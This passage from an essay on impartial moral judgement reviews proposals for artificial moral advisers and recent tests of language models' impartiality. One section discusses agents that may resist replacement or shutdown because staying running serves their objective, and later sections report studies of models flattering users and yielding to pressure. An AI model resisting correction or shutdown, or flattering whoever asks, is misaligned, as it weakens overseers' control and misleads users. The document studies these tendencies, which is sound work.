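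None of this requires a judge who takes sides. If the councillors are missing a fact, they need to learn it, and Firth's observer would know about the supper and imagine it vividly. A person can also have the relevant experience without having a stake. A woman whose mother died five years ago knows what Ruth's evenings are like, but gains nothing from a change in the timetable. She may still lean towards carers, as Aguiar's impartial spectators favoured whoever shared their starting position. People still suffering a wrong may also exaggerate, as people with a stake often do.

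Young would answer that the better-informed observer is impossible. She argued that if one person could fully adopt the point of view of someone in a different social position, their positions wouldn't really be different. But this argument would also rule out kinds of understanding that people clearly can have. A chess player can work out how the board looks to her opponent without changing seats, and the council can learn that Ruth is busy at half past five without knowing what it is like to be Ruth. Young's argument is stronger for experiences like bathing a frightened parent, which people may not be able to imagine from a description. Even then, a judge who has listened to several carers will understand more than one who hasn't.

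The reply is less helpful for real judges than for ideal observers. A real judge can accept that she should know more and still not know how to discover what she has never thought to ask about. The councillors already feel impartial. Marilyn Friedman points out that philosophers ask people to perform remarkable feats of impartial thinking, and that nobody has an independent way to confirm that they have succeeded.

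Listening to more people won't help a judge who doesn't believe them. Miranda Fricker calls it "testimonial injustice" when prejudice leads a hearer to give someone's word less credit than it deserves. A councillor who thinks that carers are always complaining may let Ruth speak for her three minutes, discount most of what she says, and still believe he is well informed. He has no stake in the timetable, so the problem isn't self-interest. In most experiments on spectators, the experimenter gives everybody the facts and nobody has reason to doubt them, whereas real judges get many of their facts from people whose word they have to weigh.

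### Closed and open impartiality

Amartya Sen calls impartiality closed when a judge considers only the views of a fixed group's members, and open when she also gives adequate attention to the views of people outside it. His main example of closed impartiality is Rawls's veil of ignorance, because the people behind it choose principles for a society they know they belong to. Sen accepts that the veil is very effective at making people see beyond their own interests, but he thinks it does little to correct the prejudices that everyone in the group shares.

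In the town where nobody counts unpaid care as a cost, some families might employ two live-in carers from abroad, who stay for a year or two and can't vote. Ten residents decide behind a veil of ignorance whether the carers should be on call all night without extra pay. Any of the residents could turn out to be an old man who needs help, or the daughter who pays for it, but not a carer. If the rule is worth 5 points to each resident, they will adopt it, even if it costs each carer 30 points. The residents then gain 50 points in total and the carers lose 60, so the twelve people lose nearly 1 point each on average.

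The residents could avoid this mistake by counting the carers, but Sen wants more than a longer list of people affected. Like Smith, he thinks we should also ask how our customs look to distant observers whose experience is different from ours. Visitors from a country that pays people to look after their own parents would ask why Ruth's fifty hours count for nothing, which her neighbours have never had a reason to ask. Smith's spectator seemed likely to share the blind spots of the people who imagined him, so Sen wants strangers to help imagine him. They can help even when they are wrong, because they are surprised by different things.

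Rawls did consider outsiders. He imagined a second veil, behind which representatives of different societies would agree on principles for relations between states. Those principles might stop the town's country from invading the carers' country, but they would only indirectly protect a carer living in somebody's home.

Open impartiality has its own difficulties. Distant observers have prejudices too, and hearing more opinions doesn't tell a judge how to weigh them when they conflict, as those of the American and Norwegian spectators did. Some of those our decisions affect can't give an opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions animals and future generations. Someone must first decide that they count, then guess how things look from their position. Gert's point that nobody can choose the group impartially is therefore a problem for Sen too.

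### How people rate impartial helpers

Peter Singer has long argued that we should value distant strangers much as we value the people close to us, and he gives 40 per cent of his income to effective charities. When his mother developed Alzheimer's disease, he spent more on her care than his own arguments allowed. In *What We Owe to Family*, McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020) quote his comment that "it is different when it's your mother" and wonder what people would have thought of him if he had given the money to strangers instead.

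In one experiment, 209 Americans each read eight short stories about people who helped someone. In one story, John helps a new neighbour carry in her furniture. She is either a stranger or a cousin he hasn't seen for years. Participants rated his moral goodness from 1 to 7, and gave him 6.27 on average for helping a stranger and 6.07 for helping kin. In other versions, where a stranger and a relative both needed help and he had time for only one, he scored 4.91 for choosing the stranger and 5.35 for choosing the relative. A second experiment with 193 people found the same pattern.

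So people give slightly more credit for helping a stranger, unless a relative needs help too. McManus and colleagues explain this by the obligations that people think they have to their kin. These are one kind of special obligation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* defines as an obligation that we owe to some people and not to everyone. John exceeds his obligations when he helps a stranger, but falls short of them if he passes over his cousin to do so. In a third experiment, he stayed at home and played video games while his cousin carried her own furniture. Participants thought this worse than ignoring a stranger, and worse than helping a stranger instead of the cousin. In a final experiment, the ratings reversed when the helper had a role that required impartiality, and participants thought better of someone who helped a stranger instead of a relative.

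The differences are small, and even the version of John who passed over his cousin scored above the middle of the scale. *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett, Faber and colleagues, 2018) made the choice starker by setting one relative against several strangers. In one story, a woman can spend the weekend with her lonely mother or help to rebuild houses after a flood. In another, a grandmother has won $2,000 and can pay for her grandson's car repairs or for mosquito nets in countries with malaria. In the first of four studies, 192 people rated her on scales from 1 to 7.

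| Average rating | She helped her relative | She helped the strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 5.91 | 5.93 |
| Loyal | 6.55 | 4.64 |
| Good friend | 6.10 | 5.05 |
| Good spouse | 6.09 | 4.90 |
| Good boss | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| Good political leader | 4.53 | 5.13 |

Participants thought the two women equally moral but preferred the partial one as a friend. The results for friends and spouses held up in all four studies. The impartial person's advantage as a political leader appeared in the first two studies but not the last two, and in the fourth study participants thought her slightly less moral.

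In the second study, 953 participants could each send up to 30 cents to a partner. The experimenters doubled whatever they sent, and the partner decided how much to return. Participants sent an average of 18.6 cents to partners who had favoured the strangers and 18.5 cents to partners who had favoured the relative. They sent less to partners who approved of killing one person to save several (17.2 cents) than to partners who objected (20.1 cents). In *Impartial Beneficence*, Everett considers impartial concern for others the core of utilitarianism. People seem to distinguish this concern from a readiness to sacrifice someone when they decide whom to trust with money.

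These studies are good evidence that people expect friends and relatives to favour their own, but expect people in certain roles not to. That is much closer to Barry's position than to Godwin's. But Godwin knew he was contradicting common opinion, and learning how common it is wouldn't have given him a reason to change his mind.

We learn even less from the studies about who judges well. From the second study on, participants rated someone who had only said what a woman called Amy ought to do in a choice involving her grandson, and they guessed from this what kind of friend that person would be. The guess may be reasonable, and Everett and colleagues adjusted the results for what participants themselves thought of the impartial choice. But loyalty to friends isn't the same as good judgement, and the studies included no independent test of whether the advice to Amy was right. They also didn't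 examine how the people being rated would settle a quarrel between two strangers. Someone who always puts her own grandson first might be perfectly fair in that case.

Participants also had a stake when they considered the impartial woman as a friend, because people benefit from friends who favour them. When they considered her as a political leader, they were among the millions of strangers she would serve, and her impartiality no longer counted against her. A fuller test would also ask the families who needed the mosquito nets what they thought of a grandmother who paid for the car.

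## Proposals for an artificial impartial judge

People expect a friend to favour her own grandson, but they don't want a political leader to do so. A machine has no grandson, and some philosophers and engineers hope that this would help it to judge fairly. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Self-interest, fear and ignorance distort people's moral judgements.
2. A machine need not have interests or fears, and it can take in more facts than a person.
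3. So a machine could judge better than people do.

The experiments with stakeholders and spectators support the first premise for self-interest, though the evidence about fear is weaker. The second premise seems safe for a machine that nobody has given goals. But the conclusion doesn't follow from these premises alone. A coin has no interests or fears either, and it can't judge the care bill. Besides impartiality and the facts, a judge needs a way to get from those facts to a verdict. People use feelings and principles for this, and whoever builds the machine has to find a replacement that doesn't bring back the old distortions.

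### Robots as saints, carers and soldiers

The computer scientist James Gips, in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, a paper he first gave at a workshop in 1991, worked out what a robot would need in order to judge actions by their results. It would need a description of the situation, a list of possible actions, a forecast of what each action would lead to, and a way of scoring the outcomes. The score would be

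*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ,

where each *p* measures how well things go for one person and each *w* is the weight that person receives. An egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0. An altruist does the reverse, and a utilitarian gives everyone the same weight.

Suppose again that paying 900 euros each puts Ruth at 0.5 and Daniel at 0.7, while the unequal split puts her at 0.8 and him at 0.3. If Daniel sets the weights as an egoist, the robot scores the options 0.7 and 0.3 and recommends 900 each. If he sets them as an altruist, it scores them 0.5 and 0.8 and recommends that he pay more. With equal weights, the scores are 1.2 and 1.1, so it recommends 900 each again. The robot's calculation is impartial in all three cases, but whether its advice is impartial depends on the weights a person has chosen.

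Gips thought that measuring well-being would be a tremendous problem, and he saw more hope in a system of moral rules like the ten Gert proposed, which include "Don't kill" and "Keep your promise". When rules conflict, Gert allows someone to break one only if an impartial rational person could advocate publicly allowing it, so a robot meant to judge impartially would already need a way to work out what such a person could advocate. Gips called Gert's condition reasonable but "tough to implement".

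Gips still thought a robot might do better than people at asking, at every meal, whether the money should feed a starving child instead. Few people could live like that, but a robot could do it all the time. He wondered whether we would like the consequences of releasing thousands of such saintly robots, and suggested that one might do best as an adviser.

Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, compare machines with people more directly. People estimate when they should calculate, overlook some of their options and favour those close to them, whereas engineers could build a machine that does none of this. The Andersons accept that people need empathy to take account of suffering, but they think a machine could learn to give suffering proper weight without feeling anything, and so would not get carried away by emotion.

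They also built a small prototype. In its test cases, a patient refuses a treatment, and a health-care worker has to decide whether to accept the refusal or try once more to persuade her. Each option gets three scores from −2 to 2, for how far it respects the patient's autonomy, avoids harm and does her good. This gives 18 possible cases. The Andersons gave the program ethicists' answers to four of them, and it worked out the rule that the worker should try again if the patient's decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either do her some harm or deprive her of a large benefit. The rule also gave the ethicists' answer in the other 14 cases.

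As far as the Andersons knew, nobody had stated this rule before, so the program had made explicit a rule that ethicists were following without noticing. But the Andersons took the right answers from one book's discussion of similar cases, so the test measured only agreement with ethicists. It couldn't have shown that the program judged better than the ethicists it learned from. In a later paper, the Andersons argue that ethicists are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. If so, their method suits a robot that reminds patients to take their pills better than it suits the case of Ruth and Daniel.

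In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin applies the argument to war. A soldier who can't tell whether the man running towards him is armed may shoot, because waiting could get him killed. A robot doesn't have to prioritise its own survival, so it can hold its fire until it knows more. Arkin writes in IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Robotic Weapons Could Reduce Civilian Casualties* that robots can "assume risk on behalf of the noncombatant". They don't have to get angry either. In a 2006 American military survey, about 10 per cent of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported hitting or kicking civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily, and those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated civilians.

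Arkin uses "ethical" to mean obeying the laws of war, so his robot has to apply a standard people have already written rather than find one. He expects it to be better than soldiers, but not perfect. He lists telling fighters from civilians among the unsolved problems, and says it is too early to know whether the project will succeed.

Some of Arkin's own evidence suggests that feelings can also restrain soldiers from killing. He cites interviews with 400 American soldiers from the Second World War, of whom 15 per cent had fired at enemy positions although 80 per cent had had the chance. Historians have disputed the figure, but if many soldiers are reluctant to kill, a robot without feelings would lack that reluctance. Some soldiers may refuse a commander's order to carry out a massacre, whereas robots would refuse only if someone had built them to do so and the commander couldn't switch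 that function off.

Some objections would stand even if the robots killed fewer civilians. *Robots and Respect* reviews two rounds of argument between Arkin and his critics. It accepts that the critics have sometimes overstated the case that such weapons are evil in themselves, but concludes that the case is still strong enough to support a ban.

### An adviser that applies the user's own principles

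*The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) starts with people who fall short of their own standards. For example, a woman who cares about the environment may throw her cup into the wrong bin because she doesn't know what the cup is made of or where the bin's contents will end up.

One proposal is software that a user could give her moral criteria. If she can't state them, the software could ask her about various cases and work out rules from her answers. She could also choose a ready-made set of criteria, such as one prepared by a Catholic expert for people who want to be good Catholics but don't know what this requires. The software would then gather the relevant facts, estimate the results of each option and check how well each fits her criteria. It would give her the best option or a ranked list. For example, someone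 who worries about farm animals might get the name of a restaurant that buys no factory-farmed meat.

Giubilini and Savulescu present the adviser as a version of Firth's ideal observer, and compare the two property by property.

| Firth's observer | The adviser |
|---|---|
| Knows every non-moral fact | Gathers the facts that the user's criteria make relevant |
| Vividly imagines all of them at once | Processes more information at once than a person can |
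| Has no particular interests | Favours nobody, unless the user tells it to |
| Feels no emotion towards particular individuals as such | Has no emotions |
| Reacts to the same act in the same way every time | Gives the same advice for the same criteria, facts and request |
| Is otherwise a normal human being | Is not a person, but normal people use it |

Giubilini and Savulescu describe the adviser as dispassionate "exactly like" Firth's observer, but Firth's observer can be appalled by cruelty, and his reactions are what make an act wrong. The adviser has no reactions and can only report how far an option agrees with principles that somebody else supplied, so its advice always has the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". Giubilini and Savulescu accept this dependence on the user because they want to respect people's autonomy, and they call the adviser quasi-relativistic.

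Daniel could therefore enter "equal shares in cash", and the adviser would recommend that he pay 900 euros. Ruth could enter "whoever does the work gets credit for it" and receive a different answer. Both advisers would have worked correctly, but the siblings would still disagree, and each could now claim expert support. Giubilini and Savulescu admit that the adviser would work equally well for a saint and a psychopath.

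Their remedy is to build in "moral filters", basic limits chosen by a group of moral experts. The adviser would never recommend killing or stealing, for example. They compare these limits to the laws of a liberal society, which protect people's lives whether or not everyone agrees with the reasons. The filters would block the right advice in the rare cases where stealing is right, such as to save someone from starving, but users would know this and could decide for themselves.

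These filters would stop the psychopath but not Daniel, whose principle breaks no law and would offend hardly any experts. If the experts set limits strict enough to stop him, they would be deciding the quarrel over the care bill themselves. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) object in *Artificial Moral Advisors* that even modest filters put some moral principles above others without any consensus to justify it. For example, a rule against racial discrimination might prevent the adviser from helping a customer who wants to support minority-owned businesses.

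Liu and colleagues also doubt that people have a settled set of values to enter. What we care about changes with our experience and with how a question is framed, so we are never free of bias when we tell the software what we believe. That is probably right, but we are less biased at some times than at others. In the Texas lawsuit experiment, people who learned their role only after reading the testimony reached more settlements. If Daniel had entered his principles years ago, when he was thinking about how his colleagues divided their work, he might well have included one about giving credit for work. The adviser could then remind him of that principle when the bill arrived, much as Smith hoped that general rules would restrain an angry man.

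Giubilini and Savulescu make a similar point about unwelcome advice. Someone who enters utilitarian principles may be advised to give away half her income. She might decide to give a third, or conclude that she isn't a utilitarian after all. Either way, the advice has made her compare her principles with her judgements about particular cases. This makes her more consistent, but she can get there by giving up the better of the two, as Daniel would if he stopped giving his colleagues credit.

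They also claim that the adviser could serve the useful functions of emotions without the harm. In their view, emotions often quickly substitute for calculations that are too hard for us, and the adviser could do those calculations. Emotions also draw our attention to morally important things before we have thought about them, and the adviser could do this by pointing out whatever is relevant by the user's own standards.

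That last phrase limits the claim. If Daniel comes home for a weekend and watches Ruth lift their mother out of the bath, he may feel ashamed, although none of his principles mentions unpaid work. He could realize from this feeling that he is missing a principle. An adviser that searches only for what his principles mention would find nothing to point out to him.

Giubilini and Savulescu concede that the adviser couldn't replace emotions in two other roles: people need feelings to act on its advice and, if approving of something is partly a feeling, to endorse it. They suggest that sensors might help by warning users when they are more prone to aggression, so that they can postpone a difficult conversation. The warning might have helped Ruth after a bad night, provided that Daniel couldn't use it as a reason never to discuss the bill.

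### What the surgeon would say on a better night

People are often bad at stating their principles, so another design starts with their choices. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) describes a transplant surgeon who was woken at three in the morning and had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would get a dead donor's kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read the files, and presumably liked some of the patients more than others. About 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for a kidney, so surgeons can't avoid such choices.

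The method begins by asking the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features of a patient should affect who gets a kidney, and which should not. The researchers remove duplicates, add features that ethicists have proposed, and ask new participants to check the list. In early results, the vast majority excluded race, gender, religion, wealth and political beliefs. Nearly everyone included urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of success. Most also wanted to count smoking and alcohol or drug abuse, but participants disagreed about criminal records and about whether parents of young children should come first.

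Participants then choose between pairs of imaginary patients for whom these features conflict. One patient might have waited longer, while the other is likely to live longer after the operation. Participants can also ask for a coin toss, which suggests they see no important difference between the patients. A computer uses the choices to build a model of each person's judgements and tests the model on new pairs. Because the model uses features that people have already called relevant, it may also show why someone made a particular choice.

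This model would still reproduce the person's mistakes, so the researchers try to work out what she would have chosen without them. To correct for ignorance, they give participants different amounts of information and measure how their answers change. To correct for confusion, they vary whether the patients differ in three, six or nine features. If someone gives great weight to age only when she has nine features to consider, she may have been overwhelmed. To correct for bias, they hide the features that participants excluded and check whether black and white patients who are otherwise alike have the same chance of getting a kidney.

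The surgeon would receive a prediction of what he would say if he were informed, rational and impartial. If it matches what he thinks at three in the morning, he can be more confident. If it doesn't, he has a reason to reconsider or ask a colleague. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want him to keep the final decision, and they treat the prediction as evidence of which choice is right, not as what makes that choice right.

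Researchers can partly test these corrections by giving participants more information and seeing whether they change their minds as the model predicts, whereas Firth could never test what his observer would feel. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg hadn't yet tried all of these experiments, and they admit that it may be hard to tell whether participants are confused or are responding reasonably to a more complicated case.

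The correction for bias depends most on a prior moral decision. Suppose the model gives the kidney to the white patient in 56 of 100 pairs, and the difference comes from postcodes. If postcodes matter only because they reveal race, the researchers should remove their influence. But perhaps patients who live far from a hospital lose their new kidneys more often, and more of the black patients live far away. The difference may then disappear when the researchers compare only patients who live equally far from a hospital. In that case, whether the model was biased depends on whether distance should count, which the computer can't determine.

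Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg use surveys to answer this question. They call a judgement biased if it results from a known error of reasoning or from a feature that shouldn't affect it, and they rely on wide agreement to identify such features. They see this as an advantage because it holds people to standards they already accept rather than imposing anyone else's.

In the town where nobody counts unpaid care as a cost, the survey would class Ruth's fifty hours as irrelevant. If one resident felt uneasy about ignoring them and let them affect her answers, the researchers would treat this as a bias and remove it. The corrected model would be less likely than she was to detect the problem. The researchers do add features that ethicists suggest, which could help if an ethicist had thought about carers. But they then ask the townspeople whether to keep those features. No survey can show which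 features should matter, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say themselves.

### A view from everywhere

Someone who wants to escape the town's assumptions could look for a judge that has learned from people elsewhere. *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) suggests that a large language model might come close to this. Developers first train such a model to predict how texts continue, using an enormous collection that includes laws, sermons, novels and the personal stories of rich and poor people. They then train it further to give answers that people rate highly or that follow written principles. Its answer to a question about fair division is based on all this training.

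Neuman contrasts this with Rawls's veil of ignorance, which seeks impartiality by asking people to set aside their identities. A rich man who imagines himself behind the veil has still been rich all his life. A language model has no wealth or childhood to forget, and it loses nothing when taxes rise. It contains descriptions of many positions in society while occupying none of them, so its impartiality might come from including many identities, which Neuman calls a "view from everywhere".

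A model trained on texts from many countries could help with the mistake that the other two designs miss. It could serve as one of Sen's distant observers and flag Ruth's hours even if nobody in her town has ever asked about them.

But people don't contribute equally to the texts. Neuman points out that educated and prosperous people write and preserve more of them, that English has a privileged place, and that outsiders often write the descriptions of marginalised groups. Caring for her mother takes time Ruth could spend writing about it, so the text a model is trained on about carers like her may come mainly from officials and journalists.

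A simple average shows what can go wrong, although language models don't literally average texts. Suppose that in nine out of ten texts about bills like the siblings', the writer favours 900 euros each, while in the tenth the writer favours 450 for Ruth. The average has her paying 855. If designers give the two views equal weight, she pays 675 and Daniel pays 1,125. Nobody argued for either figure. Both depend on how often people wrote down each view and how the designers weighted the views, even though they look like compromises between the siblings.

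Neuman expects the reply that developers could add the missing voices. They could collect more testimony from carers, for example, or have several versions of the model generate arguments from different positions before one of them produces a verdict. They would then have to decide whether a group's weight should depend on its size, its vulnerability, its expertise or its past exclusion, and whether hateful views should count at all. He concludes that "reweighting a model is itself an act of political philosophy". Someone had to choose the weights for Gips's robot too, but anyone could read them in its formula.

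An answer that sounds impartial may also have several causes. According to Neuman, a model that recommends helping the worst-off might be reasoning as Rawls did, averaging its sources, repeating what educated professionals tend to write, or using the language of fairness that its developers rewarded. To tell these apart, he suggests giving models cases about invented groups with no familiar reputation, and swapping who is rich and who is poor. He doesn't claim that models would pass. He wants models only to advise, because something isn't just merely because many people have written it. He also insists that a government can't consult carers by asking a model what carers would say.

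### When the judge has goals of its own

All three designs assume that the machine has nothing to gain. Neuman thinks this may hold for a chatbot that only answers questions, but not for an agent that remembers its past work, uses tools and pursues an objective for months. Such an agent might become "another interested party".

Suppose the agency offering to do Ruth's fifty hours for 900 euros also runs a free advice service, whose software has the goal of increasing the agency's income. If the siblings ask how to settle their quarrel, the software may recommend that Ruth stop doing the work and that they hire the agency. The software isn't greedy or afraid, but it would fail Firth's test of disinterestedness because its goal can't be stated without a proper name. It favours an option because the money goes to this particular agency.

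An agent could also acquire a stake that nobody intended. Whatever its final goal is, it will usually be more likely to achieve it if it keeps running and has enough resources, so it may have a reason to resist replacement even if it has no wish to survive. This qualifies Arkin's argument, because even if engineers leave out a drive for self-preservation, a robot that has to complete a mission still needs to stay intact, unless they also teach it when to abandon the mission.

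Neuman warns against inferring fear or consciousness from this. He distinguishes three things: a model that merely writes as though it wanted to survive, a system whose continued operation serves its objective, and a being that values its own existence. Behavioural experiments can detect only the first two. But the second is enough to compromise a judge, at least on questions about how closely people should supervise such systems, what resources they should get and when to shut them down.

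Neuman suggests that, for those questions, a veil of ignorance would have to hide from the judge whether it will turn out to be human or artificial. Engineers could tell an agent in one sentence to reason as if it didn't know this, but the agent would still have its objective, much as Rawls's rich man still has his past.

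## How impartial current AI systems are

Researchers can test a language model's impartiality by changing who is in a case, or who is asking about it, and seeing whether the model's answer changes when it shouldn't. Several teams did this on a large scale in 2025 and 2026. The newest models they tested include GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, all of which already have successors, and many of the others are older, so the results may not hold for the systems people use now.

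### How to run a swap test

In a swap test, a tester describes the care bill to a model twice, exchanging Ruth's and Daniel's names the second time. If the model first answers that Ruth should pay 450 euros and Daniel 1,350, but then answers 900 each, providing fifty hours of care lowered the daughter's share but not the son's.

One pair of answers proves little, because a language model may answer the same question differently the second time. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 personal conflicts, asking for each verdict three times. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict every time in 96.1 per cent of cases, but DeepSeek V3 did so in only 86.6 per cent. A tester therefore also has to repeat the original question unchanged. Suppose a model's verdicts differ in 8 of 100 cases when she only repeats the question, and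 in 24 of 100 when she swaps the names. The swap then accounts for roughly 16 of the changes.

She also has to check whom the changes help. If half help Ruth and half help Daniel, the model is like Gert's umpire, who is unreliable but doesn't favour either team.

Besides swapping names, testers can change a person's social group, which party asks the question, the wording or order of the options, or whether the model itself stands to gain. These changes can reveal partiality towards groups, the person asking, particular wording, and the model itself or other AI systems. A model swayed only by wording is inconsistent rather than partial in the strict sense, but the wording can still affect which person it sides with.

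### Groups, relatives and strangers

Xu, Zhu and Yan gave nine models four kinds of dilemma in which people differed in legally protected attributes, such as race or gender. Across 50,400 trials, every model showed significant bias. The favoured groups varied by model and dilemma, and the open-source models favoured marginalised groups more strongly. A model that helps someone only because of her group fails the swap test whichever group it favours, though some people may find a bias towards marginalised groups more acceptable than a bias against them.

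*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compared models' and people's choices about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. On its scale, 0 means that a trait makes no difference and 1 means that it always decides who survives. Age scored 0.2 for most of the GPT-4o family and 0.5 for people, so the models distinguished less between young and old. Whether someone was obeying the law had more effect on the models' choices than on people's (0.8 against 0.4).

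Such figures are easy to get wrong. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models gave different moral verdicts when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral preferences could not be upheld. Similarly, a model that tends to pick the first option will appear to favour children if the child is listed first more often.

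Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, guarded against this by asking every question in three forms and both orders, ten times each. They tested 22 models on dilemmas in which someone could help another person by breaking a moral rule. The other person was a stranger in one version and someone close, such as a relative, in another. For example, a person who wouldn't smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger might do so for his own child.

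Nearly all the models became more willing to endorse breaking the rule for someone close, and most of the shifts in the study were between 5 and 15 percentage points. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, closeness shifted answers by 12.2 points, more than a vivid description of suffering (10.5) or an explicit statement of the benefits (8.3). For the models, closeness had the smallest average effect of the three. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception and responded more to suffering and closeness than to benefits. But the effect of closeness on its answers barely correlated with the effect on people's across the dilemmas (rank correlation 0.09), although 20 dilemmas are too few for a firm conclusion.

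This shift doesn't show that the models were partial judges, since an impartial judge can approve of people who do more for their own children.

Models seem to give loyalty less weight when they judge what is right than when they predict what people do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about someone who witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The crimes were violence, fraud and burglary, each at a range of severities. The violence, for example, ranged from a shove in a hallway to a beating that put the victim in hospital. For every model, the median rate of answering that it is right to report the crime was above 90 per cent. The models were much less likely to answer that people do report it, and that rate fell steeply as the relationship became closer. For example,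 o3-mini answered that it is right to report a best friend for burglary, but that loyalty stops people from doing so.

The researchers also asked the models "Do you report it?", and the answers were close to the models' judgements of what is right. We can't learn much from these answers, because the models have never had a best friend. The study also didn't compare the models' verdicts with those of a large group of people, so it shows only a gap between the models' own answers.

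*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compares 21 models' ratings of 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour with those of a representative American sample. The ratings ran from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4, and the models predate the current generation. On average, the models judged cruelty and unfairness more harshly than people did, but were more lenient about disloyalty, such as an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year. For almost every developer, the more capable models were further from the human average. Kirgis suggests that developers train models to be honest, and that honesty often conflicts with loyalty in these examples.

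Someone who cares about nobody would also be untroubled by the employee's joke, so less concern about disloyalty doesn't show equal concern for strangers. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) provides some better evidence of impartiality. The models gave more altruistic answers than people did in dilemmas that set self-interest against the good of others. But altruism is easy for a model, since it has no money to lose by recommending that someone share.

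### A sympathetic defendant

In the war crimes experiment, human judges ruled differently on two defendants who differed only in legally irrelevant ways. When Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o the same case, it followed precedent instead. According to Tech.co's *Study*, it did so in more than 90 per cent of cases, compared with 85 per cent for the law students.

Tech.co also reports that sympathy swayed the federal judges 65 per cent of the time. That figure is hard to interpret because each judge saw only one of the two defendants, and nobody knows how the same judge would have ruled on the other. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a lecture by Posner, describes the influence more modestly as "at the margins". Running GPT-4o repeatedly is more like asking one judge the same question many times than like polling several judges, so its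 consistency is weak evidence about other models.

The result still favours GPT-4o if the standard is impartial application of the law. But emotional details can influence language models in other cases. In Sauter and Schirmer's dilemmas, adding details such as "terrified screams" increased models' average support for breaking a rule to help. Such details may affect a model's judgment only when it has no precedent to follow.

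### Favouring whoever is asking

In most of these experiments, the model judges people who aren't in the conversation. If Daniel asks a chatbot about the care bill himself, the chatbot is answering one of the parties, and there is good evidence that this affects its answer. Researchers call the tendency to agree with users or flatter them "sycophancy". *ELEPHANT* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, widens the term to include protecting users' self-image, for example by approving of what they did or avoiding a correction they need.

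The obvious swap test is to give a model each side's account of the same dispute separately. Much of this research uses a Reddit forum called "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. A researcher takes one of these accounts and writes a second version from the other party's point of view. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report that Cheng and colleagues found that models supported both sides in nearly half of the cases. Ruth and Daniel could each consult the same chatbot and both come away believing that it agreed with them.

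Sometimes a model is right to clear both sides because neither is at fault. A test that allows only two verdicts can't distinguish these cases from flattery. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) has this limitation because it uses a one-word verdict on each story in its 1,591 pairs.

Researchers disagree about where the flattery comes from. *ELEPHANT* found that the preferred answers used to train models reward it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* followed SmolLM3, a small open model, through its training. When the forum had blamed a post's author, the model validated that author in 4.7 per cent of replies before it was trained on example conversations and in 62.0 per cent afterwards. Later training on preferred answers lowered the share to about 52 per cent. So in this model, the validation came mainly from the example conversations. Validation can be harmless, however, since a friend can tell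 Ruth that her week sounds exhausting and still tell her that she was unfair to Daniel.

A model may also be able to judge a user's action more critically than its reply suggests. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared how seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged an action independently and when replying to the person who had done it. Their replies were more agreeable or more non-committal than their independent assessments. The models seem to have been too tactful in their replies, rather than unable to see the problem.

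Claiming innocence can make models more likely to blame the user. In one of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's cases, a man who had questioned his anxious girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea ended his account by asking whether he was in the wrong. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. Across all the cases, adding a claim of innocence raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. People often react to claims of innocence in the same way.

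The form of the request made a much bigger difference. When the researchers demanded a verdict first, the models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2 per cent of cases. When they supplied only the story, as an ordinary user might, the figure fell to 9.2 per cent, and many replies offered comfort and practical advice instead of a judgement. Another model had to sort these replies into categories, and two human readers chose the same category only 66.1 per cent of the time. Still, the direction is fairly clear, because across all the changes of format, 1,715 verdicts changed from blaming the narrator to clearing him and only 395 changed the other way.

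Leading questions sway some models more than others. *SWAY* (2026) measured how much more often six models agreed with a view when the question leaned towards it than when it leaned away. A score of 0 means the lean made no difference. On the forum's moral disputes, Mistral scored 0.52 and Claude Sonnet 0.13. In open-ended debates, Claude Haiku scored slightly below zero, so it agreed with a view slightly less often when the question favoured it. That isn't impartial either, because a user could get the answer he wanted by arguing for the opposite.

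### Pressure from experts and crowds

A good judge should change her mind for good reasons and not because of pressure alone. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested nine older models, including GPT-4o, by telling them that experts or most people favoured a particular answer, without giving any reason. Under strong pressure on factual questions, the models corrected 40.2 per cent of their wrong answers and abandoned 31.8 per cent of their right ones. On moral questions the figures were 36.8 and 37.1 per cent, so the models gave in about equally often whether the pressure was towards the correct answer or away from it, a pattern Kim and Flanigan call "directional blindness".

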